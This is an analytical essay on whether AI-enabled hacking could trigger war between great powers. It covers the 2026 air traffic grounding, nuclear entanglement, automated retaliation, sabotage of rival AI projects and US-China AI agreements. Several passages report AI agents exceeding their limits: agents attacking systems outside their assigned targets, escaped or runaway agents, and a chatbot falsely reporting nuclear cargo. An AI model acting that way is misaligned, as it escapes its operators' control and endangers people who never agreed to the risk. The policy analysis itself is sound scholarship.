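A contractor replacing copper wire with fibre-optic cable in El Dorado, Arkansas, seems to have caused the grounding. The change flooded routers across the air traffic system with more than 1,000 connection attempts every four or five seconds, and some radar feeds failed. But a second router, in Amarillo, Texas, had started sending data into the network at the same time, although technicians had upgraded it weeks earlier. Two days after the grounding, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy still could not explain the coincidence (Ma,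 2026, *Transportation secretary still doesn't totally rule out that a cyberattack may have*). He did not believe there had been an attack, but said he would tell the public if the FBI found one.

Suspicion spread beyond the government. Skinner reports that Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House of Representatives, asked for briefings and said it was unclear whether "some malignant activity" was involved. Two Republican senators also wanted more information. The activist Laura Loomer blamed foreign adversaries, without evidence, and told Americans to keep cash on hand.

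On 18 November three senior officials testified to the House Homeland Security Committee. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said these were "separate service outages" caused by maintenance and technical changes, according to KSL's *Takeaways from Mullin's testimony on cyber outages, the Texas-LSU flight and immigration*. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin was "98 percent confident" that adversaries were not involved. Christopher Raia, the FBI's deputy director, had seen no sign of malicious activity but said the bureau would keep working to be "120 percent sure". *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech* (Matishak, 2026) notes that Mullin had weakened earlier reassurances by saying on television that AI might be responsible.

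AI may have been indirectly responsible. Clayton told the committee that organisations were patching and upgrading their systems more often because of advances in computing. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) relays a Washington Sun report that banks and the NSA told Congress that hurried updates to protect against AI-assisted hackers had caused outages. If so, a race to find flaws can produce false alarms, because rushed repairs break systems in ways that look like sabotage.

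That explanation is plausible but incomplete. ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026), published eleven days after the grounding, quotes Vasant Dhar, a data scientist at New York University, complaining that "no one has fully explained anything". Officials had relied partly on the absence of online chatter and of the usual "footprints" of an attack, but a capable state would try to avoid leaving either.

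Finding no evidence of an attack should reassure officials less if they already strongly suspected one. Suppose investigators would miss half of real attacks on the first day. If officials initially see a 2 per cent chance of an attack and the investigators find nothing, their estimate should fall to about 1 per cent. If they start at 40 per cent because Chinese ships are surrounding Taiwan, the same failure and the same lack of evidence should still leave a 25 per cent chance.

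In November nobody retaliated, and the FAA restarted flights after isolating the faulty equipment. This slightly supports the view that governments wait for evidence. But no great power was threatening the United States that weekend, and waiting did the country little harm.

### Spying that looks like a first strike

Some military systems serve both nuclear and conventional forces, an overlap that the nuclear policy scholar James Acton calls entanglement. His paper *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018) gives the example of American early-warning satellites, which detect the heat of missile launches. They would warn of a nuclear attack, but they also help defend against missiles with conventional warheads.

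In a war over Taiwan, China would have a conventional reason to interfere with those satellites, because this would help its missiles get through. Suppose it breaks into a ground station to prepare. The Americans discover the intrusion and cannot tell whether China wants to study the system, weaken the defence of a base in Japan or blind the United States before a nuclear strike. They put bombers and submarines on higher alert in case the warning system fails. China sees the alert but does not know that fear prompted it, and starts to worry about its own nuclear forces.

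Acton's *Cyber Warfare and Inadvertent Escalation* (2020) applies the argument to hacking. A satellite's owner can see a missile approaching, but may not discover malware in the satellite until it has been there for months.

In 2018 the United States said it might consider using nuclear weapons in response to a major non-nuclear attack on its nuclear forces, their command systems or their warning systems. Since 2020, Russia has listed an attack on sites needed for its nuclear response among the conditions in which it might use nuclear weapons. Neither policy makes a nuclear response automatic. Both governments presumably wanted to discourage such attacks, but a threat cannot deter an intruder who does not know that a network has a nuclear role.

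Carelessness by an AI agent could therefore matter more here than anywhere else. In the 2026 incidents, agents attacked systems outside their assigned targets. An agent told to find a way into an air force's logistics network might end up in a connected communications system that also carries nuclear orders, even though its operators would have forbidden this if they had thought of it.

No publicly known intrusion has brought two countries close to nuclear war, so the argument that one could rests on how the systems work and how frightened officials might reason. The United States has ground radars that would help it check a satellite warning and submarines that could retaliate after a first strike, which give a president good reasons to wait. Acton is mainly concerned about a conventional war already under way, when several warning and communications systems might fail together and officials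 would have less time to check.

### Automated defences that answer each other

On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped push the Dow Jones Industrial Average down by nearly 1,000 points, most of it within minutes. Trading programs reacted to one another's sales faster than people could work out what was happening. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* discusses the fear of a similar "flash war", in which the speed of autonomous weapons leads to escalation that nobody intended.

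Unintended escalation might begin when one country's defensive system detects an intrusion and disables the foreign server it seems to come from. The server belongs to a telecommunications company in a rival country, and that country's defensive system treats the shutdown as an attack and responds. Both systems follow their instructions, and by the time officials meet, both countries have lost important services.

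Automatic cyber defenses could help start a war if they strike back at an attacker instead of only blocking the attack. A system that only disconnects its own computers can cause an outage at home, but it gives the other country nothing to retaliate against. In 2014 Edward Snowden told Wired that the NSA was developing a system called MonsterMind, which could automatically block attacks and strike back. He objected that attackers often route their traffic through computers in innocent countries, which a counterattack could hit by mistake. The NSA did not confirm his account, and it is not publicly known whether any great power now uses automatic retaliation.

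Faster attacks increase the temptation to build such systems. The FBI warned in November 2026 that hackers were using autonomous AI tools against companies and that human defenders might not be able to keep up, according to Raw Story's *'Seems like something'* (2026). But defenders can respond at machine speed without attacking anyone. The best AI agents still need hours to get through a well-built network, which usually leaves people time to decide whether to retaliate.

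A short delay can interrupt a spiral. In the 2010 crash, an automatic rule stopped trading in one important contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon afterwards. People can also catch a machine's mistakes. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve many more. The system had apparently registered sunlight reflected off clouds as launches.

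### Attacking a rival's AI projects

A country that expects to lose the AI race might try to stop its rival from winning. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argue that states would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let that rival gain complete dominance. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

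Sabotage could escalate in stages. A state would begin by spying on a rival's AI project, then secretly disrupt the training of its models. If that failed, it might openly hack the data centre's power supply or cooling, and finally bomb the building. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat alone would deter everyone from a reckless bid for dominance. They suggest putting data centres far from cities and making the stages clear in advance, to make an attack less likely to turn into a wider war.

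One weakness in the comparison with nuclear deterrence is that nobody has defined the point at which an AI project becomes an intolerable threat. An outsider might also not notice when a rival reaches that point, whereas a nuclear explosion is unmistakable. A nervous government could therefore attack a training run that was never going to produce dominance. If it attacked the power supply, the rival might see this as the start of a war, especially if the same power station served a military base.

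In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr credits MAIM with starting a necessary debate but prefers mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience to threats of preventive war. He and two colleagues at RAND, a research organisation with close ties to the American government, had earlier assessed the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). Root (2026) analyses the same race mathematically in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* and finds that shared dangers, such as AI that escapes control or spreads to others, could create conditions for cooperation.

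Whether sabotage looks worthwhile to a government depends heavily on how likely it thinks its rival is to win decisive dominance. Suppose sabotage would halve that chance but carry a 10 per cent risk of war. If the government puts the rival's chance at 10 per cent, sabotage reduces it by only 5 percentage points, so sabotage makes sense only if the rival's victory would be more than twice as bad as the war. If the government puts the chance at 80 per cent, the reduction is 40 points, and sabotage can make sense even if the victory would be only a third as bad as the war.

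Exercises suggest the same. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes games about developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Players who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage recommended a more aggressive response. That response would have required the American government to bypass its usual procedures, which exist partly to catch mistakes.

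*Seeing the future of AI* (Axios, 2025) describes another game about the AI race, in which governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military action to stop whoever was ahead. But the players knew that nobody would die, and they had been given a race to win. The game suggests that intelligent people find the argument for preventive attack persuasive, but it is weaker evidence that a real president would act on it.

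Real leaders would also be less sure of the facts. Burdette and Demelash ask in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* whether AGI could tempt states into war, either to secure its advantages or to deny them to a rival. An abstract in RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* suggests that uncertainty might make the pressure to attack especially strong, or might discourage leaders from taking a great risk to prevent a distant and unclear danger.

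For now, sabotaging a rival's AI project would probably gain too little to be worth the risk. Stuxnet wrecked centrifuges that Iran struggled to replace, but an AI company can restart training from a saved copy or move to another data centre. China and the United States also have several leading AI companies each, so an attacker would have to stop all of those in the target country. Sabotage would be more attractive if one project pulled far ahead and depended on a single site.

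### Evidence that cyberattacks rarely escalate

Rival states have hacked each other for decades without going to war over it. The political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen counted about 270 cyber operations between rivals from 2000 to 2016. Most were minor, and the targeted state usually responded at a similar level or not at all.

Erica Lonergan and Shawn Lonergan explain why cyber operations rarely escalate in *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023). A serious operation needs secret access that takes a long time to gain, so a state often has nothing ready when it wants to retaliate. The effects are usually limited and hard to predict, which makes hacking a poor way to do serious damage. Secrecy also helps leaders avoid a fight, because a government that hasn't been publicly humiliated can ignore an intrusion or respond with one of its own.

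Hacking can even replace violence. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump approved air strikes, then called them off, and American forces instead carried out a cyberattack on Iranian computers reportedly used to plan attacks on oil tankers. Iran did not respond with a larger attack, and the immediate crisis passed. This does not prove that the cyberattack kept the peace, since cancelling the air strikes may have been enough.

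Cyberattacks also seem to have little effect on fighting that has already begun. Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov studied more than 1,800 cyberattacks during the conflict in Ukraine from 2013 to 2016, before the full-scale Russian invasion. Neither side's cyberattacks had a noticeable effect on when the other used force on the ground.

A state may also design its attacks to avoid starting a war. The organisers of a 2026 exercise on Taiwan warned of Chinese cyberattacks that would disrupt civilian services and pressure the island without starting open conflict (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Recent Taiwan simulation highlights US cyberdefense gaps against China, experts warn*). Such attacks would still be harmful, and they would avoid war only if the attacker correctly judged what the victim would tolerate.

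A president who chose restraint after a cyberattack might face less public anger than after a similarly damaging bombing. In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider gave Americans descriptions of attacks that did similar damage by different means. Respondents were less willing to retaliate with force when the attack was a cyberattack.

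Deaths may remove much of this reluctance. Ryan Shandler and colleagues ran a similar experiment in the United States, Britain and Israel, and found strong support for retaliation only when a cyberattack killed people. But survey respondents have not lost electricity, savings or a relative, and they do not decide whether to go to war. The results are therefore useful evidence about the political pressure on leaders, but weaker evidence about what leaders would do.

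At least one government has responded to hacking with an air strike. In May 2019, after stopping an attempted cyberattack, Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas's cyber unit. But the two sides were already exchanging rockets and air strikes, and Hamas has no nuclear weapons.

### A wargame about hacked nuclear weapons

No cyberattack on nuclear command systems during a crisis is known, so Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer simulated one in a wargame with 580 players, described in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023). Each small team of players acted as the government of an invented nuclear-armed state in a crisis with another such state.

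The researchers gave some teams a secret way to disable the enemy's nuclear command system and told some that their own system had a weakness the enemy might use. Both applied to some teams and neither to others. If fear of losing their nuclear weapons drives states to strike first, the teams that knew they were vulnerable should have been more willing to use them.

Knowing about the weakness gave teams no immediate incentive to launch a nuclear attack, which counts against the simplest version of Acton's fear. The more serious danger came from teams that had a way into the enemy's command system. They tended to trust that it would work, and planned more aggressive attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces. A real attack of that kind could fail partway, leaving a frightened enemy that still had some of its missiles.

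Vulnerable teams also showed more interest in giving lower-level commanders or automated systems the authority to launch. Delegating this authority would make it harder for a hacker to prevent retaliation, but would also make a false alarm more likely to cause a launch. A better AI hacking model might make a government both more confident about attacking and more worried about its own defences.

The study had many more players than most wargames, but its 580 players were acting for an invented state and may not act as the nine real nuclear governments would. Players might use nuclear weapons more freely in a game, or hold back because researchers are watching. These tendencies should affect every version of the game in roughly the same way, so the comparison between versions is more reliable than how often any team used nuclear weapons.

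Researchers have also begun using AI as a player in wargames. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a cyber wargame in which a trained agent played Beijing, and concludes that the agent imitated Chinese behaviour effectively. Analysts could use such an agent to replay a crisis many times with different warning times. But an agent trained on China's past conduct may not predict well what its leaders would do in a war they have never fought.

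### Does a slow past predict a fast future?

Even if future incidents were just like past ones, the record could not rule out a small risk of war. If none of 270 similar incidents led to war, the true risk could still be as high as about 1.1 per cent per incident, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If the risk were 0.1 per cent per incident, there would be a 76 per cent chance of no war in 270 incidents, but a 93 per cent chance of at least one in 2,700.

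Most cyber incidents are far too small to start a war, and AI will probably add many more small ones. The risk of war depends more on how often an incident is large, public and close to a military crisis. Too few such incidents have occurred to estimate a rate.

AI also weakens some of the reasons for past restraint. If an agent can get into a network in 15 hours, a government no longer needs months to prepare a response to an attack, and two states could attack each other several times in a week. An automated attack on thousands of companies would be hard to keep secret, so leaders would find it harder to ignore. The limited effects of cyberattacks are a more durable reason for restraint, since there is still little evidence that AI can cause lasting physical damage.

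But faster hacking does not necessarily speed up the decision to go to war, because leaders still have to order a missile strike and can wait for evidence even if their networks are failing. AI might also help investigators find the cause of a failure sooner. The past is therefore a fairly good guide to what would follow a cyberattack on banks or airlines in peacetime, but a much poorer one if an attack blinds a warning system during a war or if a government lets a machine decide whether to retaliate.

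## What have the great powers agreed so far, and has it held?

The United States, China and Russia have all accepted a set of UN rules for cyberspace, and the United States has made further agreements with each of the other two. None of these is a binding treaty, and no inspector checks whether governments keep them. Most of the agreements that are old enough to judge have done little to restrain hacking. The possible exception is a 2015 pledge by the United States and China not to spy for commercial gain.

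| Commitment | Parties | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber hotline, 2013 | US and Russia | One known use over an election, then a breakdown in relations |
| UN norms, 2015 | All three, with other states | Attacks on infrastructure continued |
| No commercial cyber theft, 2015 | US and China | Intrusions fell, but the US later accused China of breaking the pledge |
| Human control of nuclear weapons, 2024 | US and China | No known breach, but no way to check |
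| AI dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | US and China | No published results, staff or alert thresholds |
| Human involvement in military AI decisions, November 2026 | US and China | No public explanation of how it will work |

### The UN norms

In 2015 experts from 20 governments, including all three great powers, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. States should not damage critical infrastructure such as power grids, attack the teams that respond to computer emergencies, or knowingly let others use their territory for unlawful attacks. They should encourage people to report vulnerabilities, protect supply chains and try to stop malicious tools from spreading. Under the other norms, they should protect their own infrastructure, help victims, cooperate against crime, respect human rights and consider the evidence carefully before blaming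 anyone.

On 23 December 2015, the General Assembly called on all states to follow the experts' report, which included a rule on infrastructure that Russia had helped write. The same day, hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with that attack and with NotPetya. Russia denies the charges. If they are right, its attack on Ukraine's electricity supply broke the infrastructure rule.

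The norms also leave a lot of room for the arms race. The rule on infrastructure covers only intentional damage that violates a state's obligations under international law. Volt Typhoon's pre-positioning has caused no known damage, so China could argue that the activity would not break the rule even if the American accusations were true. Likewise, an agency that keeps a zero-day secret can say that it encourages reporting vulnerabilities in general.

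A follow-up group failed to reach agreement in 2017, partly over how self-defence and the laws of war apply to hacking. All UN members endorsed the norms in 2021, and in July 2025 they agreed to replace the temporary groups with a permanent process called the Global Mechanism, which was to begin by March 2026. It works by consensus, so any great power can block a decision, and it cannot investigate or punish anyone. It does give rivals a regular place to talk, and it takes over a directory, opened in 2024, that governments can use to reach each other during a cyber incident.

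### The US-Russian hotline

In June 2013 Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin announced three links between their governments. Their computer emergency teams would share technical information about threats. Officials could ask urgent questions about cyber incidents through the nuclear risk reduction centres, which already exchanged messages about missiles around the clock. A secure phone line would connect the White House's cybersecurity coordinator with a senior official at Russia's Security Council.

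Less than a year later Russia annexed Crimea, and the United States suspended much of the cooperation around the hotline. According to American press reports, the Obama administration used the nuclear centres' link on 31 October 2016 to warn Russia against interfering in the presidential election. By then, hackers had stolen and leaked Democratic Party emails. American officials saw no major attack on the vote itself, but nobody can show that the warning prevented one.

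Joe Biden and Putin tried again in June 2021, when Biden handed over a list of 16 kinds of infrastructure that he wanted hackers to leave alone. In January 2022 Russia arrested members of REvil, a ransomware gang, at the request of the United States. Russia invaded Ukraine six weeks later. In April a Russian official said Washington had ended the talks and closed the channel the two governments had been using.

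### The pledge on commercial spying

On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping said that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to help its companies. They also agreed to hold regular talks on cybercrime and to set up a hotline for problems that arose.

The pledge did not cover ordinary spying. Earlier that year, the US government had discovered that hackers, widely believed to be Chinese, had stolen records on more than 21 million people from its personnel office. A repeat of that theft would not have broken the pledge. Breaches are hard to prove because the pledge depends on intent. Stealing a jet engine design breaks the pledge if the design goes to a company that sells airliners, but not if it goes only to the air force. The same distinction would apply to a stolen AI model.

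The security company FireEye counted more than 60 intrusions a month by suspected Chinese groups in early 2013 and fewer than ten by the spring of 2016. The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye pointed to other possible causes, including Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces and American pressure, such as criminal charges against five Chinese officers in May 2014. The hackers who remained may also have become harder to detect.

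CrowdStrike said it had blocked intrusions at seven American technology and pharmaceutical companies in the three weeks after the pledge, the first just one day after it. These attempts show that Chinese hackers had not stopped, but they don't show what the hackers would have done with the data.

American intelligence chiefs still reported in early 2018 that Chinese activity was well below its level before September 2015. But later that year, a senior NSA official said China was clearly violating the pledge, and prosecutors charged two men with a long hacking campaign on behalf of the Ministry of State Security. China denied the accusations.

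Given the timing, the pledge can't be the whole explanation for the fall, but American pressure could be, because it started earlier. In the weeks before Xi's visit, Washington had been preparing sanctions over cyber theft. China probably cut back on the most conspicuous theft for a while, because getting caught now had more serious consequences, and left more of the work to better-disciplined spies. If so, the pledge had some effect while it was backed by a credible threat, even though nobody could verify compliance.

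### From Geneva to Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on technology policy, judged that they reached very limited consensus and no agreement. Afterwards, the American statement raised the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese statement objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the wider relationship, while the United States saw them as a way to manage security risks.

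In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise was easy for the United States, which had already adopted the same policy in 2022, but it was new for China. Neither country is known to have broken it, but neither had announced plans to let a machine launch missiles, and outsiders can't check whether they are complying.

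The Geneva talks did not continue under Donald Trump. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* blames this mainly on the talks being run by diplomats and White House staff rather than by an institution with both technical knowledge of the best models and authority over them. The change of president and policy seems at least as good an explanation.

The subject came up again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said the two presidents had agreed to hold government talks on AI. Asia Society's analysts later noted that Washington had issued no matching statement.

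### The September agreement

On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. The Americans proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. Trump and Xi approved a dialogue and an incident channel later that week in Washington.

Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, recounts a dangerous mistake by the American military that CNN had reported two days before the New York meeting. During the war with Iran that spring, an intelligence analyst used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship, and the chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment. Huxiu suggests that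 this near miss led to the incident channel, but its only evidence is the order of the dates, and *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) had reported plans for the talks two weeks before CNN's story.

The two governments announced the result in slightly different words, as ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and said the next exchange would take place "by" November. China's State Council called it the "AI Dialogue" and said "in" November. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the new name (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but China's announcement does not use it.

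The difference in wording could matter if someone has to decide what the channel is for. Superintelligence in the usual sense does not yet exist, while an "AI incident" could be a chatbot's mistake about a ship. The White House seems to mean AI in general, so the different wording probably doesn't reflect a different policy.

The US and China disagree more clearly about where the talks should lead. China's account of the summit included a promise to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" and a statement that AI must stay under human control. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

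### What came out of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent had said beforehand that the dialogue would cover how to test advanced models before release and keep human judgment in charge, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

No clear public record shows what the dialogue produced, or even whether the officials held a separate session. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says the leaders agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety, but no published text confirms this. Five days after the summit, Caixin ran *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article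 by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, with a caption that still said the next round was set for November.

Bessent reported the most specific result the next day, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him adding that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". A rule about every military decision would cover an AI agent choosing which computer to break into next, but one limited to major actions might not cover hacking at all.

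Even the broader version might allow an agent like ECHOTRIBBLE, because an officer would still decide when to launch it, and the US Army could call that human involvement. A promise of human control would require more if it meant that someone had to be able to stop the agent. In late November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

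The incident channel is just as undefined. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported two days before the summit that public statements did not cover who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. No later publication is known to settle either point. Huxiu wrote in September that China had not named an official to take the calls and the two sides disagreed about who decides whether an incident is serious enough.

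The accidents of 2026 show why a threshold for contacting the other government matters. If some of the systems that installed Mythos 5's malicious package had been in China, an American official would have had no published rule for deciding whether to call Beijing.

The two governments may also struggle to find the right people for the job. Bessent leads for the United States, but Asia Society points out that the Treasury has little experience with AI. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, has the expertise but no power over companies. In China, no body has clear authority to judge the risks of advanced models. An alert could therefore reach someone who lacks the expertise to understand it or the authority to act on it.

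Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could fill some of these gaps.

### Confidence-building, not arms control

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, considers the AI dialogue and channel to be confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and understand each other so that an accident is less likely to escalate. She points out that, unlike an arms control agreement, they do not limit what states may build, keep or use. They would not slow either country's AI development or change which one is ahead, and they include no means of verification or enforcement. The Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow was a similar measure, which gave the leaders a faster way to ask what was happening but did not remove any missiles.

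The September agreement is therefore close to worthless as arms control, but it was never meant to be that. It is fairer to judge it by whether it would help in an emergency, such as a runaway agent that both governments want to stop. Experts have proposed going further, with limits or agreed red lines, but Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* considers these too ambitious for the next phase.

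Even as a confidence-building measure, the channel probably covers the easier part of the problem. Bessent's example topics were runaway agents and non-state actors, according to 信報財經新聞's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. If an AI company's agent escapes, its government can report it without admitting to anything worse than carelessness. If the escaped agent belongs to the NSA or the Ministry of State Security, a warning would expose a secret operation, so the government that knew most about the danger would have the strongest reason not to give one.

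### Will anyone answer?

The United States has had trouble getting China to talk during emergencies. In April 2001 an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan island, and the American ambassador spent about twelve hours trying to get a proper response from Chinese officials. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, Biden's senior adviser on Asia, said the hotline between the two countries had rung for hours in an empty room. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

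A commentary on China-US Focus, a website about relations between the two countries, called an AI incidents hotline "of questionable value" because of this history. More hotlines would not remove two obstacles to their use: Chinese officials may need approval from the top before they can say anything in a crisis, and some Chinese strategists think hotlines make it safer for American forces to operate close to China, which Beijing does not want.

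China does talk in other circumstances. General Mark Milley, then the top American officer, spoke with his Chinese counterpart in October 2020 and January 2021 to reassure him that the United States was not about to attack. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, cite a 1998 agreement on military safety at sea as evidence that the two countries can keep up regular talks on a narrow subject. But the channels have failed in the most political crises. China suspended the maritime safety talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and they resumed only after Biden and Xi met in November 2023.

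An AI alert might be easier to answer than a complaint about a spy plane, because the caller would be offering useful information and the recipient would not have to apologise or concede anything. But the alert would have to arrive quickly. If an agent needs about 15 hours to get through a network, as GPT-6.2 Astra did, a delay like the one in 2001 would use up most of the time available to stop it. The channel will depend on technicians being allowed to pick up the phone and pass on a warning without first asking Xi.

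A separate military arrangement could help with this. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) reports that the Chinese and U.S. armed forces agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

### Where Russia stands

Russia is not part of the AI dialogue or its incident channel, and it did not join the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. Governments would therefore have to communicate about an AI accident involving Russia through the UN's contact directory, ordinary diplomacy or what remains of the links from 2013.

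At the UN, Russia has long called for a binding treaty on what it calls information security. Western governments have resisted, partly because they doubt anyone could verify compliance and fear a treaty would help governments censor speech. Russia started the process that led to the UN's 2024 convention against cybercrime, but that treaty deals with criminals and digital evidence and does not limit what armies and spies may do.

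Russia's agreement with China has not clearly held up better than its arrangements with the United States. Russia and China promised in May 2015 not to carry out cyberattacks on each other. The New York Times reported in 2025 that Chinese groups had repeatedly broken into Russian companies and government agencies since the invasion of Ukraine, looking for military secrets. Spying may not count as an attack under the agreement, and the UN norms leave the same gap.

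Putin joined Trump and Xi for a meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, report that the three reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks, but set no date and made no arms control commitments. Cole (2026), in *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin's Summit*, cites an analyst who thinks China avoided committing to three-way nuclear negotiations, which it considers unfair because its arsenal is smaller. The promised talks could eventually cover hacking of warning and command systems, but the leaders have not publicly promised that they will.

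## Could limits on AI cyber weapons be verified?

Inspectors could probably find a data centre big enough to train a leading AI model from scratch, and investigators can often work out who attacked a hospital. But no known method lets an outsider confirm that a state has given up its hacking tools, or see what a few dozen AI chips in a locked room are doing. An agreement would therefore have to focus on activities that leave visible signs.

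### Why hacking tools are hard to inspect

Under New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear forces, each country could inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. The host could cover a missile's warheads so that inspectors could count them without learning their design. Chemical weapons inspectors measure stocks, test samples and watch the weapons being destroyed. In 2023 they supervised the United States' destruction of the world's last declared stockpile.

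Inspectors could not confirm that an exploit was real without learning which flaw it used, and they could then warn the manufacturer or use the flaw themselves. Król points out in *Look Toward Norms, Not Treaties, to Regulate Digital Weapons* that digital weapons work only when hidden, whereas nuclear weapons deter when a rival can see them.

Borghard and Lonergan (2018), in *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?*, describe four obstacles to an agreement. States cannot measure each other's strength. They cannot predict what new techniques will do, so an agreement might be out of date "before the ink has even had time to dry". They would struggle to detect cheating. If they did detect it, they would have to convince the other parties of who was responsible and find a proportionate punishment, perhaps long after the event.

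Detection is the most serious of these problems. People can write malicious software almost anywhere, so inspectors would need access to all of a government's networks, and they would learn how to attack those networks in the process. The alternative is to spy on the networks, but a government that discovered the spying might mistake it for an attack, which would worsen the security dilemma the agreement was meant to ease.

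This is a strong argument against a ban on hacking tools, but a weaker one against other limits. The European Leadership Network's *Cyber arms control* (2020) argues that feasibility depends on what states want to control. Nuclear verification also looked daunting at first. American aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, but The National Interest's *Why Cyber Arms Control Is Not a Lost Cause* argues that better sensors led to agreements only once people had new ideas about how to structure those agreements. The 1963 test ban, for example, covered explosions in the air, in space and under water, but left out underground tests, which were harder to distinguish from earthquakes.

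A state that hacks with AI needs security flaws to exploit, a trained model, and chips to run the model on. An agreement could limit any of these, or the attacks themselves.

### Comparing secret flaws

Nobody can verify the size of a stockpile of software flaws, because a state could hand over a hundred and keep the best ten. But rivals may be hiding some of the same flaws from each other. A flaw that both hold is less valuable as a weapon, since the rival may already have protected itself, and it leaves both countries' hospitals exposed. *ExTRUST* (Reinhold, Kuehn and colleagues, 2023) proposes a system that would let states find the flaws they have in common without revealing the rest.

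1. Each state describes each of its flaws in a standard form: the affected product, the type of weakness and the function in the code that contains it. Two states with the same flaw should produce the same description.
2. Each state converts its descriptions into codes of fixed length and adds dummy entries until every list is equally long. This hides how many flaws it has.
3. For each entry, the state also supplies two random labels. It privately decides that one will mean "shared" and the other "not shared".
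4. The states' computers compare the lists jointly, using a cryptographic method that never shows one state's entries to another.
5. The system publishes one label for each entry. Everyone can see the labels, but only the state that created them knows what they mean.

Suppose the United States enters flaws A, B and C, and China enters C and D. The United States learns that China has C but not A or B. China learns that the United States has C but not D. Neither learns what else the other has. If more states take part, each learns only that another state has C. Each state then decides for itself whether to report the flaw so that the manufacturer can fix it.

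In an earlier version, states posted their coded descriptions to a shared record, so a state could have tried out possible descriptions on its own computers until one matched, without anyone noticing. The final version prevents this by requiring the other states to take part in every comparison. Reinhold and colleagues estimate that the comparison would take about 31 minutes for five states with up to 500 flaws each, and just over eight hours for 15 states with up to 1,000 each. They based these times on a random calculation of the same size, so a working system's times might differ.

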